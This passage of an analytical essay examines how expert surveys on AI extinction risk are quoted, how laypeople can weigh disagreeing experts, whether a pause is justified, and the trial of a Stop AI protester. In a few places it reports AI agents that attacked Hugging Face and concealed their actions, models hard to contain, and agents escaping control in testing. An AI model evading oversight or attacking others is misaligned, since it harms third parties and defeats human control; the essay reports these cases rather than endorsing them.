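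The sceptics' favourite figure has similar problems. Karanam, who helped run the University College London survey, asks in a headline whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers, "Our survey suggests not". The evidence is that only about 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. The same reasoning would imply that researchers are not concerned about bias or privacy, which 4.5 and 4.0 per cent named. Only 1.4 per cent said that nothing about AI worried them.

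The 3 per cent also leaves out disempowerment (1.0 per cent), alignment and control (4.0), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6), which the team counted separately. Added to existential risk, these come to 12 per cent at most, or less if some answers were counted twice. That is well below the share who worried about how people use AI, which Karanam puts at nearly 25 per cent, but it is up to four times the figure in the headlines.

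O'Donovan and colleagues use a more accurate verb in their abstract, where they write that only 3 per cent of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. They then conclude that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The survey gives some support for paying more attention to present harms, but one question about people's top worry can't show that their other worries deserve no attention.

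### Which errors change the conclusion?

An error changes the conclusion if correcting it would leave the speaker's main claim unsupported. If a weaker version of the claim would still be supported, the error only made the claim too strong.

| Type of error | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating how many people answered | Stop AI's 2,778 researchers | Almost nothing |
| Choosing the most useful average | Stop AI's 19% | Force |
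| Using an outdated result | If Anyone Builds It's 48% | Force |
| Dropping part of the outcome | "Human extinction" without disempowerment | Conclusion, if the claim is that everyone will die |
| Turning a priority into a probability | ControlAI's "on par with nuclear war" | Conclusion, if the claim is about the size of the risk |
| Turning an estimate into a share of people | A 5% median reported as 5% of researchers | Conclusion |
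| Turning a top worry into the only worry | "Our survey suggests not" | Conclusion |

Leaving "disempowerment" out of a quotation is the hardest change to judge. The omission matters little when a protester argues that governments should treat AI as an emergency, since a permanent loss of human power would be an emergency too. It matters much more when a protester tells people that they and their families will probably be killed.

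The activists' errors in the table all make the danger look bigger or more certain. The last two errors, made by the other side, make researchers look less worried than they were. Misquotations by either side don't prove that the underlying survey is worthless.

Even a correctly quoted number can mislead people who don't know how researchers use it. Axios argued in September 2026 that inside an AI company a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while to the public it sounds as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The public's reading is reasonable, because 10 per cent means one in ten. If researchers mean only that they have no idea, a percentage is a poor way to say it, and a campaigner who repeats the figure accurately is not to blame for the confusion.

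## What can a non-expert reasonably conclude from these sources?

A non-expert can reasonably conclude that AI might cause a catastrophe and that the danger deserves serious study. Expert opinion alone doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and it is even weaker evidence about whether a pause would prevent one.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He thought this evidence could justify trusting one expert over another, but that laypeople would often have too little of it. All five kinds are hard to use when the experts disagree about AI risk.

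### Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

Building AI, forecasting events and studying AI's dangers are different skills. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that most AI researchers are the wrong people to ask about safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. PauseAI likewise calls AI safety researchers "the experts on this topic". This view suits protesters, because safety researchers give some of the highest estimates of the risk. PauseAI seems right to admit that people who fear AI are more likely to go into safety work, and to add that people who build AI probably chose the job because they expected it to do good.

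The comparison with cybersecurity is limited because a security expert can prove a weakness by breaking into the system, while nobody can yet examine a superintelligence.

Goldman distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert knows many of the right answers in a field and has methods for finding more. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and what other specialists make of it, but may be wrong about the answers. Safety researchers are clearly experts on AI risk in the weak sense. They are the best people to ask what the experiments found or what the argument for worry is. Nobody can tell yet whether their estimates of extinction risk are more accurate than other people's.

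A pause also raises questions about treaties, inspections and economic losses. A career in machine learning, forecasting or AI safety doesn't make someone an expert on those.

### Arguments, credentials, interests and track records

Laypeople can judge some of the experts' arguments for themselves. They usually can't tell whether a training method will give a model hidden goals, but they can often tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one sceptical argument in steps and calls the last step open to debate. According to this argument, AI could threaten humanity's existence only through some human frailty, and we have other good reasons to reduce human frailty, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Laypeople can see why the last step is debatable without technical knowledge,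 because people have long tried to cure carelessness and greed and haven't succeeded.

When the premises are too technical for a non-expert to judge, Goldman suggests watching how each side handles the other's objections. If one expert keeps answering them and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. He warns that a quick, confident manner is a poor guide because people can learn it.

Experts' credentials are weaker evidence of AI risk than protesters might hope. Hinton's and Bengio's prizes show that they understand neural networks better than almost anyone, so it isn't only ignorant people who worry. But LeCun shares the Turing Award with them and disagrees, and there is no formal qualification in predicting human extinction.

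Interests can distort research even when nobody lies. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the papers sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. If AI companies behaved like drug companies, they would play down the dangers of their products. PauseAI thinks AI companies did this for years, and points out that when senators asked Sam Altman in May 2023 about his old blog post on extinction, he talked about jobs.

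Others think AI companies gain by sounding frightening. Axios reported that people widely took Evan Hubinger's post about a 10 per cent risk as either "a nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares. If people can't agree on whether the post hurt or helped Anthropic, a layperson can conclude very little from the company's interests about whether the post is true.

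O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they assess. That covers campaigners and safety organisations as well as companies. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because then its members can't correct one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suspect that the field of AI safety has such a bias. They think that giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They also think AI researchers in general may overestimate the risk, because many entered the field believing that AI would change the world.

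Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today can't judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on the day can look up and check it. If a forecast of human extinction came true, however, nobody would be left to check it.

A good record on other questions is also little help in judging forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event, while the other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. The superforecasters' skill at everyday questions therefore can't show whether 0.38 per cent is a better estimate of extinction than 3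 per cent.

Some of the claims behind the forecast are easier to check. Safety researchers had warned that capable agents might evade oversight without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and hid what they were doing. A layperson can fairly count that as support for the researchers' account of how AI systems behave, but not for any particular probability that such behaviour will end in extinction.

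### When does another expert add anything?

Activists often present long lists of experts, treating each name as further support for their case. How the experts reached their opinions determines whether each name adds support.

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10 per cent chance, that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. If an expert is three times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the warning should triple those odds. Three such warnings, if independent, should multiply the odds by 27 (3 × 3 × 3), giving 27 to 9, or a 75 per cent chance. If the second and third experts only repeat the first, the three warnings together should triple the odds only once, giving 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance.

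Goldman proves more generally that a second expert's agreement with the first adds no evidence if the second would have been just as likely to agree had the first been wrong. This applies even to someone who isn't a blind follower, such as an expert who sides with a famous colleague 80 per cent of the time whether or not the colleague is right.

Experts' opinions can also depend on each other even if the experts have never met. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, each correct 90 per cent of the time. One person uses the first method and judges a chicken female. Millions of people use the second and judge it male. If everyone applies their method correctly, the chance that the chicken is male is only 50 per cent, because the millions share one piece of evidence. Similarly, if a thousand researchers fear AI only because of the same argument about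 instrumental convergence, their number adds little to the argument.

AI models are an extreme example. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas human researchers had answered anything from 0 to 100. Companies train these models on much of the same text, which probably includes articles about that survey, so it would be a mistake to treat their answers as 241 independent estimates.

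The activists' human experts overlap too. A speaker who cites Bengio's own warnings, the extinction statement and the International AI Safety Report has cited Bengio three times. The report's other contributors still add something, but the report isn't an independent assessment of Bengio's opinion. The long list of names in PauseAI's flyer has a single footnote, to the extinction statement, so the whole list comes from one document.

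Protesters can reply that well-informed people may agree because the reasons are good. When mathematicians check a proof and all accept it, nobody discounts their agreement because they read the same proof. Goldman allows that an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none adds evidence, because he might have found one. Barnett discusses a similar objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that even a borrowed opinion carries some weight if the borrower first thought critically about the source.

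Other writers think Goldman overstates the importance of independence. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, show that dependence can have different effects depending on whether experts share evidence, share a background or confer with each other. Dependence can even be an advantage. For instance, a doctor who has read a colleague's notes may catch a mistake that a doctor starting afresh would not have seen.

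The reply is good, but it works only if the experts would probably have noticed if the argument were wrong. Others can find a mistake in a proof by reading it. No experiment today could show that a future superintelligence would be harmless, so mistaken fear or mistaken confidence could survive a lot of honest checking. Bengio and LeCun have known each other's arguments for years and still disagree.

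The AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about the subject probably didn't get their fears from the AI safety community, and their median estimate of the risk was no lower than everyone else's. But they are independent because they know less about the arguments, and the experts who know the arguments best have largely learned them from one another.

### Is a 1 per cent chance enough to justify a pause?

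With their best argument, the activists try to avoid these difficulties. PauseAI follows its list of estimates with an appeal, beginning "However high your p(doom) is", not to let companies gamble with everyone's future. Elsewhere it asks whether you would board a new aeroplane if its engineers thought it had a 14 per cent chance of crashing. Most people would also refuse at 5 or 1 per cent, so the exact figure seems not to matter.

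Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. If development continues, there is at least a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone.
2. This figure is reliable enough to act on, although it is a guess.
3. Such a chance is intolerable if people can reduce it at an acceptable cost.
4. A pause would reduce it.
5. The cost of a pause would be acceptable.

**The size of the risk.** Expert opinion gives the 1 per cent figure fair support. Many specialists put the risk higher, though some of their estimates include disempowerment, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put it lower, at 0.38 per cent by 2100. A 1 per cent chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die), and a 0.38 per cent chance amounts to about 30 million. PauseAI is therefore right that the exact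 figure matters little within the range most experts give. It would matter if the true chance were one in 20 million, which amounts to 400 expected deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can rule out such a tiny figure, because there is no sound way to estimate the risk at all. Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes. No asteroid has ever caused human extinction, but astronomers can estimate the chance from records of thousands of small impacts and a good physical theory for extending them to large ones. AI risk has neither past cases nor a tested theory, so forecasters have only their judgment, whereas the aeroplane engineers would presumably have test results. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks urgent further analysis is often a better response to such rough forecasts than acting on the exact numbers.

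A protester can answer that nobody should board an aeroplane whose engineers have no idea whether it will crash. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a huge imagined loss can justify almost anything if the probability needs no support. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison is unfair to someone who sincerely thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent, because that is not minute. It does apply to the claim that the probability doesn't matter, however low.

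Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. But as a reader commented below their essay, uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies would raise it.

AI researchers have no special authority on whether a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is intolerable, because that is a moral question. Most people would probably say it is, provided the alternative wasn't worse.

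**The effect of a pause.** None of the activists' four main sources measures whether a pause would make AI safer. Surveys can show that researchers want slower progress, as one did in November 2026. That preference is relevant, but it doesn't show whether governments could enforce a treaty or what companies would do once the treaty ended. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has yet asked experts for the separate probabilities that make up its scenarios of doom. Without those probabilities, it is hard to tell which step towards disaster a pause would make less likely.

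Timing may also matter. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the dangerous system itself to study. If so, a pause of a few months just before companies release it could do more good than the same pause years earlier. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action* worried that a loud campaign against GPT-5 would make pausing "a laughing stock" if the model turned out to be harmless, and so discredit the idea by the time people really needed it. The commenter wanted to wait until there was a significant chance of imminent danger. Protesters have had a better case that it is time to campaign since November, when Axios reported that AI companies had found their strongest internal models hard to contain.

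**The cost of a pause.** Bostrom was known for warning about extinction, and his new paper came as "a bit of a shock" to people who knew his work, according to Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average without it and 1,400 with it. If it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as

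(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

These limits are far above what most protesters would accept, and there are good reasons to resist them. The calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. It also treats a small chance of a very long life as a fair exchange for a likely death, though Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would double their remaining years or kill them immediately. When he includes the option of waiting, the best choice in many of his models is a delay of months or a few years. His paper is therefore a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a short pause.

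Whether a pause would save lives overall depends heavily on how many deaths AI could prevent. As a rough calculation, suppose a pause would cut the risk from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, which would save 80 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day). If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a pause of more than about 15 months would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If it would prevent a tenth of them, the pause could last almost 13 years. Both figures ignore future generations, and including them would favour a longer pause. The surveys of AI researchers provide neither the reduction in risk nor the share of deaths that AI would prevent, so they can't settle whether a pause is worthwhile.

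### What could both sides accept?

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked what reasons citizens who disagree about religion and morality can fairly give each other when they use the power of the state. On the most basic political questions, he wanted them to rely on generally accepted beliefs, common-sense reasoning, and the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar principle to AI, arguing that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They doubt that a government that restricted openly released models could justify this to the people who benefit from them by pointing to a speculative risk.

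This test may be too strict for new dangers, which are nearly always controversial at first. By the time scientists agree, the harm may already have happened. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) classes AI as an activity for which scientists disagree about whether a threat exists at all. It argues that international law could in theory still require precautionary regulation of such activities, and criticises opponents who use the uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for action. It is also odd to apply the test only to governments. A company that trains a very powerful model is acting on the controversial belief that it can keep the model under control, and people who reject that belief are exposed to the risk too.

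A reasonable compromise is to let people cite a scientific disagreement as a fact, without letting either side treat its own answer as settled.

| Claim | Can both sides accept it on expert authority? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The risk deserves serious study | Yes | A decision on how much to spend |
| Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that very capable AI will do what people want | Largely | Evidence on whether researchers will solve this in time |
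| Independent evaluators should test the most capable models | Probably | Agreement on who runs the tests and what happens after a failure |
| The chance of extinction is 5 per cent, or any other figure | No | A method of estimating it that others can check |
| Governments should pause AI development | No | Reasons to think that a pause would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost |
| Governments should ban AGI permanently | No | The same, and a reason to think that AGI can never become safe enough |

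The case for serious study is the easiest to accept because it doesn't depend on a high estimate of the risk of extinction. Even the sceptical superforecasters of 2022 wanted more work on the risk. The case for independent testing is nearly as strong, since testing could also reveal whether a model helps people hack hospitals or make biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible, and testing seems to qualify.

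A claim that fails this test may still be true, and protesters are free to argue for it, but they need more than a list of famous names to support it. To argue for a pause, they need evidence about treaties, enforcement and the value of delay. Stop AI has a harder case to make because it demands that developers prove "absolute safety", a standard that most opponents will reject.

Opponents who claim that extinction from AI is impossible, or that a pause would do more harm than good, also have to argue for those claims, because no expert consensus supports either one.

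## Have expert warnings helped protesters who broke the law?

Expert warnings have not protected AI protesters from conviction. In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, the retired teacher from Stop AI, even though Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI scientists, had testified for the defence. An expert can help show that AI is dangerous, but a defendant who pleads necessity must also show that there was an emergency and no lawful way to deal with it. Few of the experts whom protesters cite have endorsed blockades.

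### The chained doors

On Saturday 22 February 2025, when OpenAI's offices were closed, Guido Reichstadter chained the front doors of its headquarters shut, and Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of them. KQED reports that before closing the lock, Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives.

OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), officers told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

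Stop AI had planned its legal argument before this protest. When Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner were due in court in January 2025 over three earlier blockades, the group announced that they would plead necessity because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone". By November 2025 the two men and Kaufmyn were awaiting trial together. They admitted blocking the doors and told reporters they wanted the trial to publicise their cause.

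That month a member of their defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The defendants wanted him to testify about the danger of his product. A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it and said calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if the court allowed the necessity defence.

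Kaufmyn stood trial without the other two. Kirchner had missed a hearing on 21 November, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day over threats that the authorities believed came from him. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, Gazetteer SF reported that nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since. Reichstadter went to jail in December for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI, but he was free by the time of the trial and spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference. Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to be tried in San Francisco.

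### The verdict and the sentence

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Kaufmyn was surprised, "given the testimony we had from" Russell, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) lists only the other three. The First Amendment protects protests on any subject, so the dismissal is not evidence that Russell's testimony helped.

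Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail. She was sentenced to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She was also fined, but could work off the fines with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but Gazetteer SF mentioned no appeal against the conviction. Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August and is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

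Neither Gazetteer SF nor the District Attorney reported whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Russell's appearance suggests that Begert admitted at least some evidence about the danger. The Israeli news site ynet wrote that the jurors were not persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law, which implies that they considered the question. But if a judge doesn't let jurors consider the defence, their instructions require them to convict anyone who committed the acts, even if the expert's testimony frightened them. The verdict is therefore poor evidence of what the jurors thought of Russell's warning.

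### What a necessity defence requires

California's standard jury instruction on necessity lists six things that the defendant must prove.

| What the defendant must prove | Would an expert's warning about AI help? |
|---|---|
| The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | With the harm, yes; with the emergency, only if the expert thinks the danger is close |
| There was no adequate legal alternative | Hardly |
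| The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided | A little, by making the avoided danger look large |
| The defendant actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm | It helps show that the fear was sincere |
| A reasonable person would have believed so too | It helps show that the fear was reasonable, but not that a blockade was the answer |
| The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency | It isn't needed |

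The defendant has to show that each of these is more likely than not, but doesn't have to show that extinction is more likely than not. A reasonable person might well fear a 5 per cent chance of everyone dying, so the surveys and Hinton's estimates are useful on the fifth point. Altman's testimony would have been useful in the same way, although his best-known warnings were already public.

The emergency is much harder to prove. Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 of a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years", but most of the estimates that protesters cite cover several decades, a century or no stated period. The first full International AI Safety Report, published less than a month before the blockade, reported that experts agreed existing systems were not capable enough to create a meaningful risk of active loss of control. A prosecutor could use that finding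 against the protesters. A court also has to judge what the defendant could reasonably have believed at the time. Someone who blocked a door today could cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, but neither existed in February 2025.

The requirement that there be no legal alternative is probably the biggest obstacle. The police had offered the protesters a lawful place to protest a few feet away, and the protesters could also have lobbied legislators, as ControlAI does. Stop AI can correctly answer that people had tried lawful means, most visibly the pause letter, and the companies carried on. But courts generally distinguish between having no legal alternative and having one that hasn't worked. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a necessity defence from people who had disrupted a tax office to protest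 against American policy in El Salvador. It reasoned that citizens can always petition Congress, and that such a protest prevents harm only if somebody else then decides to act. The decision doesn't bind California's courts, and Stop AI did block the company it blames, whereas the *Schoon* protesters targeted an office with no role in the war. But the court's reasoning still closely fits Stop AI's case. Reichstadter defended the blockades by saying that they had "gotten attention around the world", and attention stops an AI company only if a government, or the company, responds to it.

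An AI scientist also can't help much in showing that a locked door would prevent anything. The chain was on a closed office for part of a Saturday. Russell can explain why a machine might resist being switched off, but that doesn't help a jury decide whether the blockade delayed a model by even an hour.

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI would both help and hurt the next protester to stand trial. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before they attacked Hugging Face, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If the state proves this, a protester's fear will look more reasonable. But the suit also shows that there is a legal way to confront the company, even if only a government can use that one.

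A better-documented harm doesn't guarantee lenient treatment either. Hughes (2026) reported in *Golden Gate Bridge protesters get jail time, but felony conspiracy charges dropped* that seven people who stopped traffic on the bridge in 2024 to protest the war in Gaza also received jail time. The war was already killing people, so no expert had to forecast the deaths.

### The same expert in *Musk v. Altman*

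Russell had testified in a more famous case that spring. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, had sued Altman and the company for allegedly betraying its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour as an expert witness. On 30 April 2026, before Russell took the stand, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he could not discuss extinction or catastrophe.

Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, argued that the jury should hear about "scientifically accepted" risks. When he insisted that the risks were real, Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied, "I believe you may believe that," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Molo then said AI could kill everyone, and the judge pointed out that Musk had his own AI company despite these risks. She accepted that AI carried risks, but said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial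 intelligence," and added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. Molo's phrase "scientifically accepted" was also too strong, because scientists disagree widely about the likelihood of extinction.

Russell could still tell the jury about other risks. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, report that he covered discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis, and warned that the first company to build AGI would gain a growing lead over everyone else. Musk got round the restriction when he described why he had founded OpenAI, telling the jury that AI "could also kill everyone".

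The ruling was about relevance, which means whether evidence makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Musk had to show that OpenAI's leaders broke a commitment about how they would run a charity, and even proof that AI will kill everyone wouldn't show that they had made or broken one. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* makes much the same point about the testimony that Russell did give. In a necessity case, by contrast, the danger is part of the defence, so the same opinion from the same scientist can be relevant.

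An opponent who cites the ruling as a finding that extinction is far-fetched has misread it. The outcome of the case doesn't show whether extinction is likely either. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jurors did not decide his allegations about OpenAI's mission or any question about humanity's future. Kaufmyn's jury didn't have to decide whether AI will kill everyone either. Even if Begert let it consider necessity, it could have accepted all of Russell's testimony and still convicted Kaufmyn because she could have moved to the sidewalk.

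### Do the experts approve of the tactics?

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who signed the extinction statement, spoke at Stop AI's press conference on the morning Kaufmyn's trial opened. He urged people to take non-violent direct action immediately and said that the AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Krueger also founded Evitable, a non-profit that Stop AI's press coordinator described as loosely affiliated with the group, so he is as much an ally as an outside authority. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), he called for regulation and moratoriums to halt the growth in AI's power.

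Russell's position is less clear. He helped the defence by testifying, but an expert witness gives a court an opinion on a technical subject and needn't approve of what the defendant did. Judging by his comments on the 2025 superintelligence statement, he doesn't share Stop AI's aim of a permanent ban.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio do not appear to have publicly endorsed either the blockades or the hunger strikes, and protesters can't cite any admiration the two may hold privately. The most confrontational step Bengio has urged is for safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies, which is a legal form of noncooperation.

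Protesters can cite Hinton's 20 per cent estimate without his permission, but it doesn't show that he approves of their methods. To justify a blockade, they also have to believe that it works better than lobbying, that it won't put off people who might otherwise have helped, and that the cause warrants breaking the law. Hinton's work on neural networks gives him no special authority on any of these questions. The same is true of Krueger, so his support for direct action shows that one expert favours it, but is weak evidence that it works.

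Kaufmyn's best argument doesn't depend on an expert's approval. "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," she said of the danger, "what would you do?" Many people who believe it stay within the law, and Pho describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. They may be timid or doubt their own estimates, but they may equally think that breaking the law would backfire. Morgan reports that people in AI safety have traditionally worked with laboratories and governments, partly because they worry about being taken seriously.

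Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* featured both approaches. Kaufmyn, speaking from jail, said the technology companies were risking everyone's lives and had to be stopped. Connor Leahy of ControlAI then cited the extinction statement and called for governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, as they do with private nuclear bombs. He advised citizens to contact their lawmakers.

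Stop AI appeals to history instead, arguing on its website that non-violent movements can succeed quickly when "a large enough group of people" cooperates. Stop AI is not yet a large group. About 20 members came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Her jail sentence received far more coverage, including in Britain, Israel and the Arab world, so the protest did better as publicity than as a legal argument. Other protesters have also been willing to risk arrest. Four days before Kaufmyn reported to jail, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). Kaufmyn now hopes to win over San Francisco's supervisors because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".
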